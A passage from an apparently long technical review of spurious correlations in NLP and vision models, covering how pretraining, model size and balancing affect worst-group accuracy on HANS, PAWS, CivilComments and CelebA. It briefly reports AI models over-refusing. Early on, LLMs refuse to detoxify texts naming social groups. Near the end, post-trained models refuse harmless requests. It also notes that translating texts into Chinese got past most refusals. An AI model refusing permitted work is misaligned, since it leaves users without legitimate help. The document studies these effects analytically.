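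Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5% and depended strongly on the dataset. Mixtral refused 3.7% of the texts in ParaDetox but 32.5% of those in HateXplain. Im and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because HateXplain names social groups much more often. To see which groups were most affected, they divided each category's share of the refused texts by its share of the whole dataset:

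$$R_c = \frac{\text{share of category } c \text{ among refused texts}}{\text{share of category } c \text{ in the dataset}}$$

A value above 1 means that the models refused such texts more often than expected. The average over models and datasets was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but only 0.81 for gender and sex. These differences may reflect the severity of the texts rather than the identity terms, because the models also tended to refuse the more toxic texts, and attacks on a nationality or religion may be more severe than attacks in other categories. Replacing only the name of the group in otherwise identical texts, as Dixon and colleagues did with their templates, would separate the two explanations.

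Offensive words seem to matter less here, although the evidence is incomplete. About 20% of the refused texts in HateXplain contained a swear word, compared with about 50% in the second dataset, Davidson, and 60% in ParaDetox. To tell whether swearing makes a refusal more likely, we would also need to know what share of all texts in each dataset contain a swear word.

Im and colleagues also avoided most refusals by translating the English texts into Chinese, having them detoxified in Chinese and translating the results back. The refusal rate fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. The Chinese versions attacked the same groups, so many of the refusals probably depended on the English wording and not just on the group targeted.

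## What pretraining changes

Pretraining uses no entailment or toxicity labels, so it can only change what a network later learns from labeled examples. It can't itself teach the network that word overlap is a bad reason to predict entailment. To measure pretraining's effect, researchers train the same network from pretrained weights and from random ones ("from scratch"), then test both versions on examples where cues like word overlap point to the wrong label.

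### The same network from two starting points

Tu and colleagues made this comparison with the smaller BERT. They fine-tuned it on MNLI and tested it on HANS, then fine-tuned it on QQP and tested it on the Quora part of PAWS. They also fine-tuned the larger BERT and two sizes of RoBERTa, which was pretrained on about 160 gigabytes of text, ten times as much as BERT. Each score is the mean of five runs of up to 20 passes through the training data, except for ESIM, whose scores come from earlier work.

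| Model | Pretraining text | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT, from scratch | none | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| ESIM | none | 78.1% | 49.1% | 85.3% | 38.9% |
| Smaller BERT | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| Larger BERT | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| Smaller RoBERTa | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| Larger RoBERTa | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

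On HANS, pretraining raised the smaller BERT from chance to 62.5%, and the larger RoBERTa reached 77.1%. On PAWS, pretraining made almost no difference. The best pretrained model scored two points higher than BERT trained from scratch, which is within the margin of error for 677 test pairs, and the smaller BERT did worse with pretraining. All six models scored below the baseline of always answering "not a paraphrase", which is right about 70% of the time.

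### Removing the counterexamples

A common explanation for the gain on HANS is that varied pretraining text lets the model handle patterns missing from its fine-tuning data. Tu and colleagues suspected instead that pretrained models learn more from the few counterexamples in the fine-tuning data, such as the 727 fully overlapping non-entailed pairs they had counted in MNLI.

To test this, they ranked MNLI's non-entailed training pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. They removed pairs from the top of the list, fine-tuned the models on the rest and measured accuracy on HANS. As a control, they removed the same number of training pairs at random.

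Removing random training examples did not lower accuracy on HANS, but removing high-overlap pairs lowered it for every model. With 6.4% of the training data removed this way, most of the pretrained models were close to chance, no better than models without pretraining. The larger RoBERTa did slightly better. Pretraining alone had not taught these models to reject the overlap rule.

The experiment doesn't show that the 727 pairs alone produce the gain. The 6.4% removed is about 25,000 pairs, and 97% of them have only partial overlap. Removing them also makes overlap a more reliable sign of entailment in the remaining data, which strengthens the shortcut.

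Scores on the three parts of HANS, each half entailed and half not, also suggest that counterexamples matter. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples are of the lexical-overlap type, and the smaller BERT did best on that part of HANS, scoring 75.8%, compared with 59.1% on the constituent part and 52.7% on the subsequence part. RoBERTa scored 11 to 13 points higher than BERT on all three parts, so more pretraining also seems to help where counterexamples are very rare.

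Models learn the counterexamples slowly. Tu and colleagues tracked BERT's loss on non-entailed MNLI pairs with at least 80% overlap. This loss took more than 15 passes through the training data to approach zero, much longer than the average loss did. Accuracy on new pairs of this kind leveled off around the tenth pass, compared with the fifth for all pairs. Developers usually stop after three or four passes, when accuracy on ordinary test data has nearly stopped rising, so they miss part of the improvement. Even after twenty passes, Sagawa and colleagues' BERT model still got a third of new pairs in its worst group wrong.

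These results suggest that pretraining helps a network generalize from a few examples instead of memorizing them. To reject "The doctor paid the actor" after "The doctor was paid by the actor", a network has to represent who paid whom. A network with random weights would have to learn this from the few MNLI pairs that clearly require it, but memorizing those pairs is an easier way to reduce its loss on them. Pretrained BERT probably has this information already, as McCoy and colleagues concluded, so the same few pairs may be enough to teach it to apply the information to new sentences.

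PAWS fits this explanation if its counterexamples are too few and too hard to learn. Of the 364,000 pairs in QQP, only 247 are non-paraphrases with exactly the same words. PAWS is also harder to learn than HANS, and BERT and RoBERTa become less accurate on it as the sentences get longer and more complex.

### Which of two rules a model learns

When a training set contains no counterexamples to a spurious cue, the cue and the intended feature predict the labels equally well, so the model's choice between them depends on the tendencies it had before fine-tuning. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied how these tendencies change with the amount of pretraining.

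They built 20 classification tasks, each pairing a linguistic feature with a surface feature. In one task, the linguistic feature is whether the main verb has the "-ing" form, as in "Cats who eat mice are purring" but not in "Cats who are eating mice purr". The surface feature is whether the sentence contains "the". In the training set, every sentence has both features or neither. In the test set, every sentence has exactly one, so a model that learned the surface rule gets every answer wrong.

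The score is the correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic rule. It is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic rule and −1 if it always follows the surface rule. Separate control tasks, in which only one feature predicts the label, test whether the model can detect each feature.

Warstadt and colleagues pretrained twelve RoBERTa models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the smaller published RoBERTa, which they estimated was pretrained on about 30 billion words. Most models passed the control tasks, even with little pretraining. But on the ambiguous tasks, all twelve new models mostly followed the surface rule. Only the published RoBERTa followed the linguistic rule with any regularity, and it still often chose the surface one. Models thus need far more pretraining before they tend to use a linguistic feature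 than they need to detect it.

The researchers then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with counterexamples. The table shows how many counterexamples it took before models began to follow the linguistic rule over the competing one.

| Words of pretraining | Share of counterexamples at which the linguistic rule begins to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | never fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
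| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | already under way at 0% |

For one pair of features, irregular past-tense verbs and capitalized words, the published RoBERTa needed 10 counterexamples in 10,000 (0.1%). Fully overlapping non-entailed pairs make up a similar share of MNLI, between 0.07% and 0.19% depending on the count. The amount of pretraining made a difference in these tasks at about those rates.

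Whether models relied on a cue also depended on its type. Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but they readily used capitalization. The published RoBERTa usually ignored the word "the", even though that word predicted the label perfectly.

These results come from artificial sentences and simple grammatical features. Warstadt and colleagues expect entailment to require more pretraining because it also depends on meaning and knowledge of the world. Only one comparison covers the step from 1 billion to 30 billion words, and RoBERTa's text also came from more varied sources, including news and web pages.

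In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) addressed an apparent contradiction in earlier research. Probing classifiers, small classifiers trained on a model's internal representations, can recover a lot of grammatical structure, but fine-tuned models often fail challenge sets that require this structure. As *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) summarizes the result, two factors together predict how much a feature influences a model's decisions: how easily the feature can be extracted after pretraining and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contain.

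A model may therefore need few or no counterexamples if it can access the roles in a sentence as easily as the individual words, but it will need many if the roles are much harder to extract. This would explain the results on both HANS and PAWS. Lovering and colleagues caution that they have not shown the relationship to be causal. To test whether it is, researchers could make a feature easier to extract, for example by first training the model to parse sentences, and then check whether the model uses that feature more.

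*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) gives a theoretical argument about single-word cues. A model predicts a masked word using only the surrounding words, so the prediction can't depend on the masked word. For example, masking "gay" in "I am a gay man" leaves an ordinary introduction. A classifier that used such predictions would be less exposed to the cue.

The paper acknowledges gaps in the argument. Pretraining doesn't identify in advance which word is the cue, and the model's predictions for the *other* words can still depend on it. Developers normally fine-tune on the output for the whole, unmasked sentence, and the paper only conjectures that the benefit carries over. The argument also doesn't cover word overlap, which isn't a single-word cue.

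### When the starting weights stop mattering

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, are more skeptical. They argue that pretraining helps a model with inputs unlike its fine-tuning data but does not correct biases within those data. Their starting point is a theorem about logistic regression, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of input features. With inputs x, labels y of 1 or −1 and weights w, the loss is

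$$L(w) = \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i w^\top x_i}\right)$$

The theorem makes two assumptions. The training inputs must lie in a subspace W that is smaller than the whole input space, which means that some directions of variation never occur in the data. The loss must also have a minimum, which rules out data that the classifier can separate perfectly. If both hold, gradient descent with a suitable step size η converges to

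$$\hat{w} = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \text{proj}_{W^\perp} w_{\text{init}}$$

The first term depends only on the fine-tuning data. The second is the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to every fine-tuning input. Pretraining can therefore affect the final classifier only through directions that these inputs do not span.

The proof follows from the form of each training step:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \sum_i \frac{y_i\, x_i}{1 + e^{\,y_i w_t^\top x_i}}$$

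Each gradient descent step adds a weighted sum of training inputs, so it stays within W and leaves the part of the weights perpendicular to W unchanged. The loss is strictly convex within W, so it has a single minimum there, which gradient descent reaches from any starting point.

A small example connects the theorem to word overlap. Let o be 1 if the hypothesis uses only words from the premise and −1 otherwise, and let r be 1 if the roles match and −1 otherwise. If o and r agree in every training example, each training step changes the two weights by the same amount, so the difference w<sub>o</sub> − w<sub>r</sub> keeps its starting value. For a test pair with full overlap but swapped roles, the classifier's score is w<sub>o</sub> − w<sub>r</sub>. Pretraining therefore determines the answer, as in the ambiguous tasks of Warstadt and colleagues. Once the training set includes counterexamples,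 the data determine both weights, regardless of their starting values.

The example also shows why the theorem doesn't carry over directly to BERT. MNLI contains counterexamples, but BERT still does much better on HANS with pretraining than without. The theorem treats the input features as fixed, whereas pretraining a deep network changes the features that its last layer receives. A network trained from scratch may have no usable feature for r. Large networks can also fit nearly all their training examples, and then the loss may have no minimum. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the theorem only for intuition and test the idea with experiments, mainly on images.

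### In-support and out-of-support shifts

"Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training Is Right for You" distinguishes two ways in which test data can differ from training data. A shift is *in-support* if every test input could reasonably have come from the training distribution and only the proportions have changed. For example, 90% of the cats in the training photos might be indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors, while the test photos reverse this. A shift is *out-of-support* if some test inputs could not reasonably have come from the training distribution, such as photos taken at night when all the training photos were taken by day. The paper's rule of thumb is that pretraining can help with out-of-support shifts but not with in-support ones.

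They measure this help as effective robustness, the amount by which a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its ordinary accuracy would predict. They fit the prediction to models trained from scratch:

$$\text{ER}(M) = \text{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(M) - \Phi\big(\hat{a}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{ref}}(M)) + \hat{b}\big)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which makes the relationship between the two accuracies closer to a straight line, and â and b̂ are the slope and intercept of that line. A pretrained model that is more accurate on both kinds of data may therefore have an effective robustness of zero.

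In one set of experiments, Cohen-Wang and colleagues created four shifts from ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. For the first of two in-support shifts, they gave half of the training images a color tint specific to their class and the rest a random tint, then gave all test images random tints. For the second, they changed how common the classes were. The two out-of-support shifts were tints that never occurred in training and images turned upside down. Pretrained models had close to zero effective robustness on the in-support shifts and substantial effective robustness on the out-of-support shifts.

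Results on existing datasets were similar. Of 55 pretrained models, none had an effective robustness above 1.8 points on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set of similar photographs, even though the largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion image–text pairs. Some of these models had large gains on a test set of sketches.

The closest experiment to the worst-group problem uses CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits. Of the people pictured, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a classifier of hair color can use gender as a shortcut. A pretrained model fine-tuned on all of CelebA had worst-group accuracy only slightly higher than its average accuracy predicted. Fine-tuning the same model on just 64 images of women, half of them copies edited to change only the hair color, gave it high accuracy and high effective robustness. It also worked better on men than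 models trained from scratch on such data. Pretraining made this small dataset sufficient, but the bias still had to be removed from the data.

In another experiment on satellite images, Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined pretraining with last-layer retraining on balanced groups. The combination had higher effective robustness than either method alone, and the two methods mostly corrected different errors.

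### Do the two accounts conflict?

Tu and colleagues report accuracy on HANS without adjusting for accuracy on MNLI, but better MNLI accuracy alone is unlikely to explain the gain they found. BERT trained from scratch and ESIM differ by ten points on MNLI, yet both score about 50% on HANS, as do the three models without pretraining that McCoy and colleagues tested. If HANS accuracy stayed flat as MNLI accuracy rose further, the pretrained models would also score about 50%. The smaller BERT scores about 12 points above that and the larger RoBERTa about 27, which gives a rough estimate of their effective robustness. The same calculation gives an effective robustness of roughly zero on PAWS.

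The estimate for HANS is uncertain because none of the models without pretraining exceeds 78% on MNLI, while the pretrained ones score 84% to 89%. Accuracy on HANS could also stay flat while models nearly always answer "entailment", and then begin to rise even without pretraining.

If the gain is real, it seems to contradict the rule of thumb, since MNLI contains counterexamples. Cohen-Wang and colleagues respond that very rare counterexamples make a shift almost out-of-support. They saw a similar exception in their tint experiment, where pretrained models showed some effective robustness when 90% of the training images had the tint of their class and the other 10% had a random tint. On this view, pretraining helps a model extrapolate from a few counterexamples but leaves the underlying bias in place.

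This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the rule harder to apply. Blond men make up less than 2% of CelebA, a much smaller share than the 10% of images with random tints, but pretraining helped little on CelebA. Rarity alone therefore doesn't predict when pretraining will help. It probably also matters whether pretraining has supplied a feature that fits the counterexamples, as Lovering and colleagues' results suggest.

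The removal experiment is also hard to reconcile with a simple version of the rule. Removing the counterexamples from MNLI makes HANS less like the training data, so the benefit of pretraining should, if anything, grow, but it nearly disappears. The logistic-regression example suggests that without counterexamples, the outcome depends on which feature has the advantage after pretraining. For entailment, that feature seems to be overlap.

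The two accounts differ mostly in emphasis, and both leave a role for better data or group-robust training. Tu and colleagues conclude that training sets need more varied examples, because pretrained models don't extrapolate to patterns missing from those sets. Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude that neither more pretraining data nor larger models will overcome a biased training set. This second conclusion is stronger, but the evidence for it comes mainly from images.

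### BERT and RoBERTa trade places

Ravuru and Srivastava's comparison is a useful test of these ideas because RoBERTa's additional pretraining helped on HANS but not on CivilComments. The table adds several of their other results, all means of three runs with average-loss training except in the last row.

| Test | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, all pairs | 52.4% | 74.5% |
| HANS, not entailed: lexical overlap | 9.5% | 80.5% |
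| HANS, not entailed: subsequence | 1.4% | 30.2% |
| HANS, not entailed: constituent | 5.3% | 40.7% |
| MNLI, worst of the six negation groups | 62.1% | 71.3% |
| CivilComments, worst of the 16 groups | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| CivilComments, worst group after refitting the last layer on balanced groups | 70.7% | 72.1% |

RoBERTa scores 3.3 points lower than BERT on CivilComments. This gap is larger than variation between runs would normally produce, since the standard deviations are 1.3 points for BERT and 0.7 for RoBERTa. But each model had just three runs, so the gap is only modest evidence that RoBERTa is worse.

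Part of the 22-point gap on HANS may come from unequal training. Ravuru and Srivastava made five passes over MNLI with each model, but used batches of 1,024 pairs for BERT and 450 for RoBERTa, so BERT received about 1,900 updates and RoBERTa about 4,400. They also set BERT's learning rate to rise over the first 2,000 updates, so it may never have reached its full value. In Tu and colleagues' longer training runs, the gap was about half as large.

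The difference in test type probably doesn't explain the reversal. HANS is a challenge set and the CivilComments score comes from a group test, but RoBERTa also led on the group test for MNLI. That result is weak evidence by itself, because the worst group has only 87 pairs and the nine-point lead is a difference of eight pairs.

A more likely reason is how common counterexamples are. Counterexamples to the overlap rule are very rare in MNLI, so a model that learns more from each one has a large advantage. In CivilComments, a third of the training comments are non-toxic and mention an identity, so even a model with less pretraining has plenty of evidence that identity terms often occur in non-toxic comments. Under both accounts, more pretraining should help little here, though neither implies that it would hurt.

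Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that stronger pretraining may make a model learn the identity shortcut more strongly. This is possible in principle. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an image classifier that remained sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning because its pretraining data had included them as a category. RoBERTa's web text may likewise contain more hostile comments about minorities than BERT's books and encyclopedia articles.

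But another of Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments suggests the opposite. They had a language model rewrite comments to remove a cue and measured how far the predicted probability of toxicity fell. Removing terms for sexual orientation lowered it by 49.4 points for BERT and 47.6 for RoBERTa, and removing religious terms lowered it by 43.0 and 42.6 points. The edits often removed other cues too, so these figures overstate the effect of the identity terms, but they give no sign that RoBERTa relies on those terms more than BERT does.

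The similar reliance on identity terms may be irrelevant, because BERT's worst group is toxic comments that mention Christians. Like DistilBERT, BERT scores low because it misses abuse, and training on average loss encourages these misses because toxic comments are rare. RoBERTa may just be slightly more likely to predict "non-toxic".

The last row of the table supports this explanation. Ravuru and Srivastava kept each network's features fixed and refitted only the final classifier on data balanced across groups defined by label and cue. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy rose by 16 points to 72.1%, slightly above BERT's. After pretraining and fine-tuning, its features already contained the information needed for that score, but training on average loss had not produced a final classifier that used it well.

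## What model size changes

Larger language models are usually pretrained on more text, so comparing two released models rarely shows the effect of size alone. To isolate size, researchers change a network's width or depth and keep the pretraining data the same. Some of these studies found that larger networks do worse on minority examples, while others found that they do as well or better. Differences in training objectives explain most of this apparent conflict.

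### Fitting the cue and memorizing the exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that very large networks did worse on minority groups even while their average accuracy improved. They worked with images. For CelebA, where gender is a shortcut for hair color, they trained a convolutional network from random weights at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they took the features of a pretrained network, projected them at random onto 1 to 10,000 dimensions and trained a linear classifier on the result. The harm appeared with a reweighted loss, which counts each of the G groups equally, however small it is:

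$$R_{\text{rw}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g} R_g(\theta)$$

This objective should protect the minority groups, and it did so in small networks, but the benefit shrank in networks large enough to fit every training example. With plain average-loss training, worst-group error was high at every size.

To see how this can happen, take the first section's 1,000 training examples, in which a cue points to the right label 950 times and to the wrong one 50 times. Suppose the intended feature is harder to read and gives the right label for only 90% of the examples in each group.

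| | Rule based on the cue | Rule based on the intended feature |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples the rule gets wrong | 50 | 100 |
| Error, counting all examples equally | 5% | 10% |
| Error, counting both groups equally | 50% | 10% |
| Accuracy on new minority examples | 0% | 90% |

A small model can't memorize the exceptions, so the objective determines which rule it learns. Average-loss training favors the spurious cue, while the reweighted loss favors the intended feature. A large model can start from either rule, memorize the exceptions and bring the loss to zero. Reweighting doesn't change a loss of zero, so it no longer favors either rule.

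The choice then depends on which solution training tends to reach, and it tends to reach the one that needs less memorizing. In a linear model with many inputs, for instance, gradient descent favors small weights, and every memorized example needs some weight of its own. Suppose the chosen feature has weight 1. An exception then has a score of −1, and raising it to +1 takes a correction of 2. If the corrections for different examples don't overlap, the squared size of the weights for k exceptions is about

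$$\|w\|^2 \approx 1 + 4k$$

That is 201 for the cue and 401 for the intended feature, so the large model learns the cue and memorizes 50 examples. Memorizing those examples doesn't help it with new ones. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues proved a more careful version of this argument for a linear model.

In the example, the model relies on the cue because the cue fails on fewer examples (the 5% in the minority) than the intended feature does (10%). Their simulations point to the same two factors, the proportions of the groups and how clear a signal the cue gives. The argument implies that discarding majority examples should help large models. With 50 examples from each group, the cue still fails on 50, but the intended feature fails on only 10. Discarding data this way did lower minority error in their large networks, where reweighting had failed.

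### Average-loss training

Pham and colleagues tested how model size affects worst-group error when training doesn't reweight the loss. They trained image networks and BERT on the average loss until the models fitted nearly all the training data, then averaged the error over the last ten epochs to reduce noise. Size made almost no difference to worst-group error in networks trained from random weights. In pretrained networks, worst-group accuracy rose with size on Waterbirds and MNLI and stayed about level on two CelebA tasks. The largest pretrained ResNet (152 layers) had about 18% lower worst-group error on Waterbirds than the 18-layer version.

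These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. In the worked example, average-loss training favors using the cue in a small model, while in a large model, a tendency to memorize less favors using it. Small models gain an advantage from reweighting that large models can lose, but small models never gain it from average-loss training.

The example also suggests why pretraining might turn a flat trend into an improvement. If a larger pretrained model could detect the intended feature with a 3% error rate, that feature would leave 30 exceptions instead of 100, fewer than the cue's 50. Pham and colleagues did not test this explanation and left the effect of pretraining on worst-group accuracy to future work.

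Pham and colleagues recommend larger pretrained models only when group labels are missing. When labels are available, they recommend group DRO, which reached 77.7% accuracy on MNLI's worst group, compared with 67.5% for their own average-loss models. They took the group DRO figures from a 2019 study by Sagawa and colleagues, who trained their models differently. The difference in training matters a lot for Waterbirds, where Pham and colleagues report 39.5% for average-loss training and Sagawa and colleagues report 60.0%. On MNLI the two baselines are close (67.5% and 65.7%), so group DRO's advantage of about ten points is more trustworthy.

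### Class balance and the interpolation threshold

The interpolation threshold is the model size at which a network first reaches 100% accuracy on its training data. LaBonte and colleagues studied pretrained models above and below this threshold, and also varied how they balanced the classes. Class balancing gives each class equal influence in training and doesn't require group labels. It matters for CivilComments, where toxic comments are rare, but not for MNLI, whose classes are already equal in size.

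With suitable balancing, larger models generally did better on the worst group. The gains reached 12 points among models past the threshold and 40 points among those below it. The largest gains came on MNLI, which none of the BERT models fitted completely. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, increasing model size either made no difference to worst-group accuracy or lowered it, most severely on CivilComments. Even with suitable balancing, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments fell slightly as models grew past the threshold. Average accuracy rose with size in every case, including those where worst-group accuracy fell.

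The choice of balancing method matters. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed during long training when the method repeated examples of the rarer class or multiplied their loss. This probably happened because the network memorized those few examples, which fits the memorization argument. Discarding examples of the larger class worked better on CelebA but hurt performance on Waterbirds, where one of the small groups belongs to the larger class.

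LaBonte and colleagues also repeated Pham and colleagues' ResNet experiments, this time with balanced classes. Balancing made the benefit of model size much larger on Waterbirds. On CelebA, it raised accuracy at every size but did not change the trend.

| | Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues | Pham and colleagues | LaBonte and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Random (CelebA); fixed pretrained features (Waterbirds) | Random and pretrained | Pretrained |
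| Objective | Reweighted loss; average loss for comparison | Average loss | Average loss, with and without class balancing |
| Balancing | By group | None | None or by class |
| Data | CelebA, Waterbirds, synthetic data | CelebA (two tasks), Waterbirds, MNLI | CelebA, Waterbirds, CivilComments, MNLI |
| Sizes | Widths 1–96; 1–10,000 projected features | ResNets with 18 to 152 layers and other image networks; BERT at several widths and depths | BERT with 4–109 million parameters; image models with 3–88 million |
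| Effect of size on the worst group | Harmful past the point of fitting all the data | None from random weights; none or positive with pretraining | Mostly positive with suitable balancing; otherwise none or harmful |

LaBonte and colleagues describe the 2020 experiments as average-loss training on unbalanced data. But increasing model size did harm when the loss was reweighted, so the disagreement is smaller than their description suggests.

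They also suggest that size helps so much on MNLI because the dataset is too complex for these models to fit completely. That explanation is doubtful for the largest model, which they trained to an average loss of about 0.01. When the model gets a pair wrong, it has given the right label at most half the probability, so the loss on that pair is at least 0.693. The model can therefore have been wrong on at most about 1.4% of the training pairs. A model that fits over 98% of its training data has plenty of capacity to memorize exceptions.

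The weakness of MNLI's negation cue may be a better explanation. In Waterbirds, the background predicts the label of nearly every training image, but only 7% of MNLI's training hypotheses contain one of the four negation words. A model that has learned the negation cue therefore still needs to learn inference for the other 93%. A larger model learns inference better, and some of that skill probably carries over to the pairs with negation.

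### Exact figures from small BERT models

LaBonte and colleagues show their size trends only as curves, but Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto (2024) give exact figures for almost the same models in *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?* They fine-tuned each model to minimize average loss and averaged the results over five runs. Their version of CivilComments has four groups.

| BERT parameters | MNLI, average | MNLI, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
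|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 64.9% | 19.3% | 92.0% | 54.3% |
| 11 million | 72.6% | 40.5% | 92.6% | 56.5% |
| 29 million | 75.9% | 47.4% | 92.7% | 55.4% |
| 41 million | 79.0% | 55.5% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
| 109 million | 82.6% | 64.1% | 93.0% | 52.2% |

On MNLI, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy falls from 46 points to 19 as models get larger, so worst-group accuracy improves more than average accuracy. Another experiment suggests that larger models rely less on negation. When Gee and colleagues kept only the neutral and contradictory pairs, the smallest model scored 14.1% on its worst group and the largest scored 67.8%. The smallest model's score is far below the 50% expected from guessing, which means it was systematically wrong, as it would be if it took "never" as proof of a contradiction.

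On CivilComments, the largest model has the highest average accuracy and the lowest worst-group accuracy. Gee and colleagues suspect that BERT easily overfits this dataset and that smaller models overfit it less. Most of the smaller models did better than the largest on toxic comments both with and without an identity term. The largest model therefore seems to miss more toxic comments in general. This suggests that the rarity of toxic comments contributes to the problem at least as much as the identity shortcut does. That rarity would also explain why class balancing changes the trend.

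Size is only one influence on worst-group accuracy, and on CivilComments it is a fairly weak one. Gee and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of BERT's weights in three ways. All three versions have the same listed number of parameters, but their worst-group accuracy ranged from 35.2% to 60.2%. That 25-point range is about six times the spread between model sizes in the table.

Tests on HANS also show that parameter counts can mislead. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) reports that two ALBERT models learned to handle HANS although they have fewer parameters than a small BERT that didn't. ALBERT reuses weights in several layers, so it does more computation than its parameter count suggests. The smaller RoBERTa also generalized more consistently than the larger BERT, in line with the effect of additional pretraining text described in the previous section.

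The three MNLI studies are not fully independent, because Gee et al. and LaBonte et al. used the same published family of small BERT models, and Pham et al. varied width and depth in the same way. All the models in the table are also tiny by current standards. GPT-3, from 2020, has about 1,600 times as many parameters as the largest of them.

### Fine-tuned models with billions of parameters

No published study appears to fine-tune one model family at several sizes above a billion parameters and report accuracy on MNLI's negation groups or the CivilComments groups. The available results each cover only part of this.

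*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports that Google's 11-billion-parameter T5-11B, fine-tuned on SNLI, scored 98.95% on the lexical-overlap part of HANS. Half of those pairs are entailed, so the model must have been right on at least 97.9% of the non-entailed pairs. The smaller BERT scored 16% on the non-entailed pairs in the original test. T5 also differs from BERT in its design, pretraining text and fine-tuning data, so size may account for only part of the improvement. A large model can still learn the overlap rule, as Zhang and Pavlick's 7-billion-parameter model did from data without counterexamples.

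For toxicity, the closest evidence is *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which studies hate-speech detection. Ding, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B and measured accuracy for each targeted group, such as Buddhists or Christians. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. Neither method was consistently better for the worst group, and varying the number of LoRA weights made little difference. Limiting the number of trainable weights might have helped if memorizing exceptions were the main problem.

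This is weak evidence against the memorization account, because LoRA fitted the training data about as well as full fine-tuning did. Both language models have about 7 billion parameters, so the study can't show a size trend. Each group combines hateful and harmless texts, so group accuracy doesn't show whether a model flags too many texts or too few.

Marchenko and Somov report newer worst-group results for much larger models, but they tested the models on MultiNLI without fine-tuning them and grouped the pairs by genre instead of by negation. A high score on their worst group would therefore be weak evidence about whether a model relies on the negation shortcut.

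The best evidence on whether size makes robust training unnecessary comes from a different task, reward modeling, in which a model scores other models' answers. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) studies reward models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters that take both images and text but tend to rely on the text alone. Larger models were more accurate overall, but all three sizes did poorly on some difficult transfers from one dataset to another. Giving more weight in training to examples where the text-only shortcut fails raised average accuracy on unfamiliar data by 6.4 points at 2 billion parameters, 6.8 at 4 billion and 10.4 at 8 billion.

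So the largest model gained the most, whereas we would expect it to gain the least if size were already removing the shortcut. But the largest model is only four times the size of the smallest, and the scores are averages over new datasets, not worst-group accuracies. Size trends can also be erratic. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) planted cues in the training data of Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and found no consistent ordering by size.

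### Correlations in the pretraining data

A larger model might be better at ignoring the quirks of a small fine-tuning set and still learn the correlations in its pretraining text. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested this with invented biographies of 20,000 people. With probability ρ, they set an attribute such as birthplace according to the person's surname, and otherwise they drew it at random. They then pretrained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on half of the biographies and fine-tuned them to answer questions about people in that half and to say "I don't know" about anyone else.

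As ρ increased, the models recalled fewer facts about the people in their training data, and they more often answered questions about unfamiliar people instead of declining to answer. The larger models got worse too. The experiment isolates the correlation well, but it covers only a tenfold range of sizes and uses short biographies written from templates. Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and other large models on factual questions. These models were more confident, even when they were wrong, if the names in the question and answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. The problem therefore also occurs in large models, but these tests don't show how it changes with size. The names may also appear together because of a real connection.

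There is a theoretical reason to expect such correlations to persist. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyzes average-loss training in a simplified setting and measures how strongly a model's output follows the label when only the spurious part of the input, such as the water behind a boat, matches that label. It proves a trade-off between this reliance and the loss on ordinary test data, so using the spurious cue can improve prediction. If the correlation also holds in the pretraining text, a larger model's better prediction of that text is no reason to expect it to discard the cue.

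Evidence from released language models is still limited. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) finds that language models associate particular sentence structures with particular subject areas and do worse when the two no longer match. It describes its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative, because the training data of these models are unknown, and it did not test reasoning models.

Models can also learn accidental correlations during post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched for ordinary behaviors that models apply in the wrong context, such as refusing a harmless request. They found examples in every model they tested, including leading models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. They traced many of Tülu 3's failures to patterns in its post-training data, which its developers had released.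 The leading models differ in much more than size, so comparing them does not reveal a size trend.

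## Training for the worst group when groups are labelled

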